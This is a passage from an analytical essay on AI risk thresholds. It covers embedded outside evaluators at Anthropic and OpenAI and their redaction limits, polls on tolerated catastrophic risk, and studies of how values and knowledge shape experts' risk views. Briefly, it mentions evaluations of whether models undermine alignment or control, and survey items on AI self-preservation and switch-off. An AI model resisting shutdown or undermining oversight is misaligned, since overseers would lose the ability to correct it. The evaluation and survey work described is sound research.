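Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the company can still require some redactions.

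METR's first results concerned Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

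METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two organizations had seen much the same evidence, and their disagreement was mostly about how to describe a borderline result. A company's interests could most easily influence this kind of judgment, because neither description is plainly false.

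Later data left the matter unsettled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures METR published in November. Scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so an assessor who wanted a result below two, or above it, could have found a defensible method.

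Readers outside the company can't check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on redacted material. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment, although that is better than having only Anthropic's. The terms were contentious, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

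OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In November the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI lists the subjects of the assessments as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the assessors do not seem to be reviewing where it sets its thresholds.

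Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the program fell short of Altman's promise.

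Outside assessors may also share the outlook of the people they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to the company's models and needs the company's permission to continue.

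Those ties did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. METR's lack of authority is a more serious limitation, because it cannot make Anthropic treat a threshold as crossed. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by government agencies that can impose penalties.

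## The view that the public should set the acceptable level

An outside assessor with the power to block a release would still need to know how much risk is too much. On the democratic view, the people exposed to the risk should decide that, because most of them had no part in building the model and never agreed to the danger. Specialists would estimate how likely a catastrophe is, much as Richard Jeffrey proposed, and the public would judge how bad it would be compared with losing the model's benefits.

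*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, starts with a public decision on an acceptable failure rate. It argues that engineers can't make this decision and that companies shouldn't make it for themselves. No major jurisdiction has made it yet. Ordinary risk management can start from the organization instead. One standard technique, described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), uses risk-bearing capacity, the amount of risk an organization can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A company could apply this technique correctly without considering how much risk people outside the company can bear.

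AI experts do not seem eager to let the public set the level. Those whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed rated the general public lowest as a source of advice, though still positively.

### Consent, fairness and legitimacy

The claim that exposed people should decide can rest on consent, fairness or legitimacy, and these do not always lead to the same answer.

A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate even though she understands the operation far better than the patient. By analogy, an AI developer needs permission from the people it endangers. But a catastrophe could reach all eight billion people, and if each of them had to agree, one person could block any release. The same rule would ban driving, since drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it. To avoid this problem, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk,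 but that others may override it when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, face some danger from cars but benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

Fairness depends on who gets the benefits and who bears the losses. A developer's shareholders might make billions from a model, while a farmer who never uses it runs the same risk as they do of dying in an engineered pandemic. A government could reduce that unfairness without consulting anyone, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause. People can also consent to an unfair arrangement because they need the money.

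Legitimacy concerns who has the right to make decisions that bind people who disagree with them. A speed limit set by a parliament can be legitimate even if it is foolish and some drivers voted against it. Legitimacy is probably the best argument for public control of AI thresholds, because nobody can choose a stricter limit just for herself. This argument supports a decision by an accountable institution, which need not follow the latest poll. If 80% of people in a poll accept a risk, the other 20% still have not consented to it, but a legislature can use the poll as evidence of what the people it represents want.

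### What Australians said they would accept

Few polls have asked people how much catastrophic risk they would tolerate. One that did is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which covered 933 Australians. Its technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel (2026) presented the main results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* and used them to argue for AI-specific regulation.

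Most respondents (94%) expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a fifty-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe, and 74% worried more about too little government regulation than too much when they had to choose.

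With 933 respondents, chance alone could move these figures by up to about three percentage points, and an unrepresentative sample could move them further. Noetel paraphrases the questions, so it is unclear from his article whether respondents took "catastrophic" to mean human extinction or something much smaller.

The question about climate change and longer lives comes closest to asking for a threshold. Under the release rule, someone who refuses a 1% risk thinks a catastrophe would be at least 99 times as bad as losing those benefits. Since half refused, the median respondent's threshold for those benefits was about 1%. The benefits of a new model are usually much smaller than an end to climate change. If a model brought a hundredth of the benefit, the same respondent's threshold would be about 0.01%.

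The delay question implies a looser bound. Waiting ten years to reduce the risk by 4.5 percentage points is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 22 times as bad as the wait.

These answers are hard to reconcile. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not rule out a 1% risk of catastrophe for a large enough reward. Even a 1% chance of killing just a tenth of humanity would mean eight million expected deaths, more than 50,000 years' worth of deaths from commercial flying. Perhaps these respondents wanted aviation's standard for ordinary products and would relax it for extraordinary benefits. They may also not have seen the two questions as being about the same thing.

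### Rebuilding the comparison with flying

Noetel claims that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as flying, or 30,000 times by AI experts' estimates. He compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

He puts the risk of dying on a flight at one in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. The two figures are consistent, since airlines carry roughly 4.5 billion passengers a year. For AI, he cites forecasts from people with good records in prediction tournaments, who give a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

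Those percentages match the results of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its research director discussed the results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) estimated a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, including a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction. The AI specialists' medians were 12% and 3%.

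Noetel's article does not show the calculation, but these forecasts come close to both of his ratios. Suppose the world has eight billion people, the period is 75 years, and any catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity. For the superforecasters:

- extinction: 0.38% × 8 billion = 30.4 million expected deaths
- smaller catastrophes: (2.13% − 0.38%) × 800 million = 14 million
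- yearly average: 44.4 million ÷ 75 = 592,000
- ratio to flying: 592,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 3,900

The specialists' forecasts give 4.16 million deaths a year and a ratio of about 28,000. The Dreamliner comparison is also consistent, since five crashes a day would kill 592,000 people a year if each plane carried about 320.

The ratio therefore compares expected deaths per year across the whole world. The per-flight figure appears beside it in the article but plays no part in it. Other units give different results:

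| Comparison | AI | Flying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths worldwide per year | 592,000 | 150 | 3,900 |
| Yearly risk, averaged over everyone alive | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 53 million | 3,900 |
| A year of AI against one flight | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 30 million | 2,200 |
| Yearly risk to someone who takes two flights | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 15 million | 1,100 |
| Yearly risk to someone who takes twenty flights | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 1.5 million | 110 |

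Dividing the 2% chance of catastrophe by the one-in-30-million risk of a flight would be a serious mistake. The resulting ratio, about 600,000, compares a risk over 75 years with one over a few hours, and an event that might spare most people with one person's death.

The ratio also depends on the assumed death toll. It would fall to about 1,500 if every catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity, and rise to about 15,000 if every one caused extinction. In the reconstruction, about two-thirds of the expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction, which is especially hard to estimate.

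A forecast with a much higher probability can produce a much lower ratio. UQ News (2026) reported that experts gave five of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next five years, even if the world adopted pragmatic safeguards. Those catastrophes could be financial or political, so the forecast doesn't imply a death toll. But if one of them killed exactly a million people, a 10% chance over five years would equal 20,000 expected deaths a year, about 130 times the toll from flying.

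The Dreamliner comparison also presents a small chance of an enormous disaster as a steady stream of deaths. Noetel describes this as the risk Australians "currently face", although the forecast runs to 2100 and much of the danger may come from systems that do not exist yet. The tournament also took place before the release of ChatGPT. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050, but such an event could be far smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity.

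Noetel's broader conclusion is more reliable than his number. Even if the superforecasters' probabilities were a hundred times too high, AI would still cause about 40 times as many expected deaths as flying.

The limit the 94% were asking for is harder to determine. A cap of 150 expected deaths a year would limit the yearly chance of extinction to about one in 53 million. The same cap would allow two AI disasters every year that killed 75 people each, and both would count as catastrophes under California law. If people wanted each use of AI to be as safe as a flight, a standard of one death per 30 million conversations would allow about 12,000 deaths a year at a billion conversations a day. A regulator would have to choose among these interpretations before enforcing "aviation safety".

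### What other polls asked

American voters also favor delay, at least in principle. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from an online panel, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answer. The institute argues for stronger AI regulation, and its question left out how long the wait might be and what people would lose by it.

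In the same survey, 62% of respondents said government should lead in setting safety standards, while 24% said companies should. This question is more directly relevant to legitimacy than most poll questions are.

Other Australian polls measure worry about AI instead of tolerance for its risks. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, found that 65% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), by the polling company Roy Morgan, reported that 25% thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within twenty years. Many Australians who want very safe AI therefore probably do not expect it to kill everyone soon.

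Surveys outside rich English-speaking countries mostly cover trust and regulation. Melbourne Business School surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Nicole Gillespie, who led the study, told Government News (*Mandate for stronger AI regulation*) that there was a clear public mandate for stronger regulation in all 47. But people who want stronger regulation could accept a 1% risk or refuse even a one-in-a-million risk.

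### Objections to relying on the public

Aviation is a difficult example for critics of expert-set limits, because experts set the standard that Australians want AI to meet. *Bounding the Black Box* credits "expert consensus processes" with aviation's limit of one in a billion. Passengers never voted on that number and seem content with it. A defender of public control can answer that aviation had accidents to learn from, and that passengers can refuse to board. *Bounding the Black Box* makes a related point about AI in emergencies, such as collision avoidance and urgent medical decisions. No consensus on failure rates exists there, so a public process would have to create one.

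Answering a survey takes little effort, and people who support a ten-year delay may not mean it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. But inaction is weak evidence that people accept a risk, a problem that also affected Chauncey Starr's attempt to infer acceptable risk from accident records. People can reduce their risk on the road by buying a safer car, but they can't buy anything that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, and one letter to a legislator would barely change it.

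People also struggle with small probabilities. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years would lose about five months of expected life from a 1% chance of dying now, while the bargain in SARA offered her 20 years. If she was thinking only about herself, refusing looks like a mistake. But she may have been thinking about her children or the survival of humanity, or may not have believed in the promised benefits. Researchers could learn more by asking randomly chosen groups about risks of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. If nearly the same share refused each one, the answers would be of little use in setting a limit. Even then, specialists could describe the outcomes in more familiar terms, citizens could choose between them, and a regulator could convert those choices into probabilities.

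Wording is a more serious problem. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative to a ban was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. Australian polls vary too. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, while Lowy's figure in March was 64%. (The campaign's summary nevertheless reports that "most" Australians thought so.)

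Some results, however, hold up under very different wordings. Across the institute's eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78% and always exceeded opposition by a wide margin. These results are good evidence that American voters do not want companies left to regulate themselves, but they do little to support any particular probability, which a risk threshold requires.

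National publics also differ. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and noted that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in Britain and the United States. It also found that the Global South was "starkly underrepresented" in the research. If each country set its own limit, the most permissive one could expose everyone else to risks that cross borders, such as a pandemic. Giving every country a veto would let the strictest decide for the world. This is a strong argument for international agreement, but not for leaving the decision to developers, whose executives represent far fewer people than any national electorate.

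Australians make up about 0.3% of the world's population, and no poll can reach people who are not yet born, who could lose their chance to exist if AI caused extinction. Delaying AI would also harm people. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 600 million would die during a ten-year delay, some perhaps from diseases that better AI could have helped to cure. Older people have the most to lose from waiting, yet in the American survey 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35.

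Nobody can consent on behalf of the unborn, so consent cannot justify the risk to them. A legislature can still give weight to their interests, as governments already do when they set standards for storing nuclear waste. Asking people about an extra 20 years of their own lives cannot show whether voters would want the legislature to do this, or how much present benefit they would give up for it.

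## Whether AI risk judgments follow values

If AI specialists' values affect how dangerous they think AI is, the choice of specialists partly determines the threshold. Studies of nuclear power and climate change make such an effect plausible, but there is much less evidence about AI. Surveys find a weak correlation between AI scientists' politics and their views of risks such as job losses and inequality. Nobody seems to have tested whether it also holds for engineered pandemics or loss of control.

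### Politics and risk among AI scientists

The most detailed evidence comes from a doctoral dissertation, Bao's *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In March and April 2022, Bao emailed 29,655 scientists at American institutions who had published AI-related papers, and 8% responded. Bao excluded respondents from the arts and humanities and those who said their work was unrelated to AI, leaving 2,199.

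The scientists rated how likely AI was to have certain consequences, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). Bao calculated a risk score by averaging their ratings of whether AI would worsen inequality, give some people too much power, threaten personal liberties and displace workers. The benefit score covered the economy, national security, health and the fight against terrorism. The scientists also placed themselves on two five-point scales from liberal to conservative, one for economic issues and one for social issues. To measure deference to scientific authority, Bao asked whether scientists "know best what is good for the public".

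Bao used regression to estimate how each trait was related to the two scores when the other traits stayed the same:

| Trait | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conservatism | −.07 | .10 |
| Social conservatism | −.11 | .10 |
| Deference to scientific authority | −.09 | .09 |
| Belief that science is the best way of knowing | −.03 (not significant) | .22 |
| Attention to political news | .16 | −.03 (not significant) |
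| Attention to science news | .07 | .06 |

These figures are standardized coefficients, which give the change in a score, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), when a trait rises by one standard deviation. For social conservatism, one standard deviation was about one point on the five-point scale. A scientist one point more conservative on social issues scored about 0.12 points lower on the seven-point risk scale. Someone at the conservative end of both political scales would score about 0.75 points lower on risk and about 0.8 points higher on benefit than an otherwise similar colleague at the liberal end.

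Few pairs of colleagues differ that much. The average scientist was left of center, scoring 2.2 on social issues and 2.6 on economic ones, where 3 is the midpoint. If every member of a panel were one point more conservative than their field on both scales, the panel's average risk score would be only about 0.2 points lower.

Bao's model explained 10.2% of the variation in the scientists' risk scores, with political ideology, deference and belief in science together adding 4.6 percentage points of that. If someone picked two of these scientists at random and guessed from these values alone which one sees more risk, the guess would be right only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Using everything else Bao measured as well would raise that to about 60%.

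The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because people answer rating questions inconsistently and Bao had to measure some values crudely. For example, scientists' answers to three questions about deference were so inconsistent with each other that Bao used only one of the questions. But measurement error would have to be large to reduce a dominant influence to 4.6%.

Values explained more about benefits, adding 8.6 of the 11.8 percentage points explained in total. Most of that probably came from the belief that science is the best way of knowing, which had by far the largest coefficient. This matters for thresholds because the release rule also depends on benefits.

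Risk and benefit scores were almost unrelated in Bao's model, with a coefficient of −.04. Among the experts Brauner and colleagues surveyed, those who saw more benefit tended to see less risk. If a general feeling for or against AI lay behind both judgments, Bao's scientists should have shown this pattern more clearly. Many of them instead expected AI to do both a lot of good and a lot of harm.

Bao also sorted the scientists into groups with similar answers. This ambivalent group was the largest, at 41%. A supportive group (23%) expected high benefits and lower risks, and a skeptical group (21%) expected the reverse. The skeptics were the most liberal, averaging 1.78 on social issues compared with 2.43 for the supporters, but both groups were left of center. When asked whether advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks, skeptics averaged 1.83 out of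 5 and supporters averaged 2.70, so even the supporters leaned slightly toward protection.

Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a journal version in 2025 with different group sizes. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), it put 40.9% of the scientists in the ambivalent group, 28.8% in a group with middling views, 20.6% in the positive group and 9.5% in the skeptical group. The skeptics' share was less than half what it had been in the dissertation. Bao had suggested in the dissertation that future work sort scientists and the public together. If the journal version did this, it probably moved the boundaries between groups. Whatever the reason, the proportion of AI scientists who count as skeptics depends heavily on the method. The regression results do not depend on the grouping, because Bao calculated them from individual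 scores.

### Harms that Bao did not ask about

Bao's questions concerned inequality, power, liberties and jobs. Liberals and conservatives argue about these even when AI isn't involved, so political differences in the answers are to be expected. None of the questions concerned mass death, a cyberattack on infrastructure or a model escaping human control.

The wording also makes the result hard to interpret. Bao asked how likely AI was to give some people "too much power". A liberal and a conservative might expect the same concentration of power but disagree about whether it is too much. Their answers would then differ because the question includes a value judgment, even if their values had no effect on what they expected. The question about displaced workers is closer to a question of fact, but Bao's regression combined it with the other three questions.

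A link between politics and catastrophic risk could be stronger, weaker or reversed. For example, conservative scientists might worry more than liberal ones about terrorists with biological weapons and less about corporate power. Bao also collected the answers months before the release of ChatGPT, when AI models could not do most of what today's thresholds cover.

### Values and AI among the public

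Researchers have studied values more thoroughly among the general public. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021. It measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions adapted from Kahan's worldview scales, along with general risk aversion and "techno-skepticism", a distrust of new technology.

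They then compared two statistical models of people's attitudes to AI. Both included traits such as age, income and political orientation, but only one included direct effects of the four values on attitudes.

| Attitude | Variation explained without values | With values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit society | 11.0% | 26.2% |
| AI needs careful management | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Government should regulate AI | 8.4% | 20.1% |
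| People should use AI | 46.1% | 47.0% |

The last row barely changes because both models also used perceived benefit to predict support for AI. In the other rows, adding values more than doubled the variation explained, a much larger effect than Bao found among scientists.

Part of that increase is circular, since the measure of techno-skepticism included the statement "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Individualism and egalitarianism are better tests because their questions do not mention technology.

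Individualists tended to support AI, as they do other technologies. Egalitarians did too, although they are usually more suspicious than other people of new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggested that people may expect automated decisions to weaken unfair hierarchies. Values may still shape these judgments, as cultural cognition holds, if AI means something different to egalitarians than a nuclear plant does. But a theory that can explain either support or opposition after the fact is not much help in predicting who will want a strict threshold.

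Conservative members of the public were more hesitant than liberals about using AI, except for predictive policing and autonomous weapons, which they supported more than liberals did. They were also less willing to let government regulate AI. The title of another paper, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, also describes conservatives as more reluctant. But among the scientists in Bao's study, conservatives saw more benefit and less risk. The studies asked different questions, so the contrast is not exact, but it is a good reason not to guess at experts' views from polls of the public.

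O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 master's students who had just finished an online AI course. Most worked in computing, but only 11.8% worked directly in AI. They were less individualistic, less techno-skeptical and more egalitarian than the public. The sample was too small for the main model, but a simpler, exploratory analysis suggested that values were related to support for AI in broadly the same ways in both groups.

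The students' answers are also some evidence against the claim that technologists approve of whatever earns them money. On a five-point scale, they rated the social benefit of self-driving cars 1.29 points higher than the public did, and that of automating labor 0.76 points higher. But they rated recommendation systems, which earn technology companies large profits, 0.16 points lower. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues thought the students' values and backgrounds might explain their optimism better than self-interest does. They acknowledged that other kinds of AI experts might answer differently. That seems especially likely for people whose employer is about to release a model.

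### A public not yet divided by party

AI has not become a partisan issue in America the way climate change has. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys in which national samples of American adults rated different kinds of scientists on qualities such as competence, honesty and caution. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists in 2023, but only 7% for AI scientists in 2024 and 2% in 2025. On a five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but in 2025 they rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher.

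People of all political views had doubts about AI scientists. In 2025, they rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97 on average, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. They gave AI scientists the lowest rating, 2.33, for avoiding unintended consequences. A panel of AI scientists that set a threshold would therefore start with fairly low public trust, but distrust would differ little between the parties.

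Walter and colleagues asked about scientists rather than the size of any risk. A small difference between left and right can also hide larger effects of particular values. In O'Shaughnessy's survey, individualism, which is more common on the right, and egalitarianism, which is more common on the left, were both associated with support for AI. These effects would partly cancel out in a comparison of liberals and conservatives.

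### Men and women in the field

Earlier research found that men and women in the same scientific field often judge risks differently, though gender is not itself a value. Something similar seems true of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, reported in 2025, the men were considerably more positive about AI than the women.

Pew found its experts among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, whose subjects ranged from technical research to business, ethics and identity. If a larger share of the women worked on ethics, differences in field may explain some of the gap between men and women. The gap was small in Bao's analysis, which accounted for research field. Men scored 0.20 points higher than other scientists on the seven-point benefit scale, and the two groups did not clearly differ in how much risk they saw.

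Men and women may also have different harms in mind. In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers around the world to name their biggest worry about AI. Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. Even a strict threshold for biological weapons would not address that worry.

### Whether knowledge explains the disagreement

People may also disagree about AI risk because some of them know more than others. If so, education could settle the dispute, but people who favor this explanation disagree about which side is ignorant. Brauner and colleagues suggested that experts' familiarity with AI may lead them to give risk less weight in their overall judgment. Many people who work on AI safety instead think that researchers dismiss catastrophic risk because they have never studied the arguments for it.

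Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested the second idea on 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. Participants rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

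Field found that beliefs about AI tended to cluster into two views. The first holds that AI is a controllable tool, that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The second holds that AI could become an uncontrollable agent, that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

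Field's account of "two distinct world views" probably oversimplifies. The analysis linked pairs of beliefs with correlations as low as .25, so many people hold one belief without the other. The academics, who made up about two-thirds of the sample, averaged close to the middle of the scale on most of the relevant statements. They also agreed fairly strongly, at 3.95 out of 5, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

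People who were more familiar with safety ideas tended to be more concerned. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated (correlation of −.23). Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Knowledge, at least as Field measured it, leaves about as much unexplained as values do. Its correlation of −.23 corresponds to about 5% of the variation, close to the 4.6 percentage points that values added in Bao's survey. This is not a fair comparison, because Field and Bao asked about different risks and used different kinds of statistics.

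Field's percentages also rest on small numbers of people. Only about a quarter of the sample, perhaps 20 to 25 people, knew scalable oversight well. Three or four of them trusted the off switch, but eight to ten would have if they had answered like everyone else. The published breakdown by job fits a total of 86 people, only eight of them safety researchers. Most of those eight came from an AI safety fellowship that also funded the study.

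### Learning or self-selection

Field concluded that some skepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. The survey cannot establish this. Studying safety research may make people worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to look for it.

Suppose 30 out of 100 researchers are worried about catastrophe and 70 are not. Eighteen of the worried researchers and seven of the others read about AI safety, and nobody changes their mind. A survey would then show that 18 of the 25 readers (72%) are worried, but only 12 of the 75 non-readers (16%) are.

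Suppose instead that only 16 of the 100 people are worried at first, and 25 chosen by lottery do the reading. On average, four of those 25 will already be worried. If the reading convinces 14 more, the survey will again find 18 worried people among the 25 readers and 12 among the 75 non-readers. This is the same result as in the first case, where the reading persuaded nobody, even though here it persuaded two-thirds of the readers who were not already worried.

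Values could also produce the correlation. A person who distrusts powerful institutions might both fear AI companies and enjoy reading their critics. Friends and colleagues could produce it too, particularly in a field with its own forums, fellowships and vocabulary. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" shows that someone has encountered a particular argument, but it also suggests that they belong to the community that makes it. The people most concerned about AI were slightly less familiar with the ordinary machine-learning ideas, so each side could argue that the other knows too little.

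Field's survey included an experiment that avoided self-selection by randomly assigning participants one of four passages to read. Three warned about dangerous technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't discuss existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern afterward, but there was no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or roughly 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale, although comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive. The experiment also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for months of study.

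In Bao's results, attention to political news predicted perceived risk better than any of the values did. Scientists may learn about AI's harms from the news, or those who already care about power and inequality may follow politics more closely.

A better test would use a lottery to choose which researchers could join an oversubscribed AI safety course, and survey all the applicants before the course and a year later. Both groups would have wanted to take the course, so later differences between them would show its effect. The surveys would not show whether the course had taught participants something true or merely persuaded them, so the organizers would also need to test whether participants had become better at predicting what AI models can do.

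### Expectations about future AI

Some disagreement may come from beliefs about where AI is going, which are neither values nor knowledge of established facts. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of 4,260 people, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or control of AI as their main worry (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%).

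This need not reflect politics, because a person who does not expect very powerful AI has little reason to fear it. But expectations cannot be the whole explanation. People who thought general intelligence inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but in Field's survey, the people most worried about catastrophe tended to want slower development. Two researchers can expect the same technology and draw opposite conclusions from it, perhaps because their values differ.

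Only about 3% of all respondents named existential risk as their main worry, which O'Donovan and colleagues interpreted as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets. But the question allowed only one answer, so it measured people's top worry, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who worries most about misinformation might still want a strict threshold for biological weapons.

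### The people who write thresholds

No published study seems to have measured the worldviews of the people who write AI thresholds or decide whether a model has crossed one. Some surveys measured values and others covered views on catastrophe, but none did both. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys conducted in 2022 and 2023, but local officials do not set thresholds for frontier AI.

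A study could answer the question by recruiting the specialists and executives who make these decisions at AI companies, along with outside evaluators and the officials who oversee the companies. Each participant would read the same file on an invented model, describing its test results, specialists' ratings and safeguards. They would then estimate the probability that releasing the model would lead to an attack killing more than 50 people, give the highest probability they would accept, and say whether they would release it. The researchers could ask about values several weeks earlier to keep the questions from influencing one another.

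They could also change one detail at random, as Kahan and his colleagues did with the judges. The likely attacker could be a foreign terrorist group in half the files and a corporation sabotaging a rival in the other half, with the test results and everything else about the attacker kept the same. If that change affected individualists' and egalitarians' probability estimates differently, their values would be affecting their view of the facts. If they gave similar probabilities but accepted different levels of risk, the disagreement would be about values in the ordinary sense, and a company could use its specialists' estimates without adopting their tolerance for risk.

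The researchers could measure knowledge by asking participants to predict the results of finished but unpublished experiments, such as how many novices completed a laboratory task with a model's help. This would avoid rewarding participants for merely knowing the right vocabulary. The researchers could then check whether risk judgments still varied with values among people who predicted equally well.

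The main difficulty would be finding enough participants. Researchers would need roughly 650 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .11, about the size of Bao's coefficient for social conservatism, and fewer people than that may set or apply these thresholds. They would need only about 85 for a correlation of .30. A realistic study could therefore detect a strong influence of values but would probably miss a weak one. The companies would also have to let their staff take part and promise not to look at individual answers.

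## Which harms count as catastrophic

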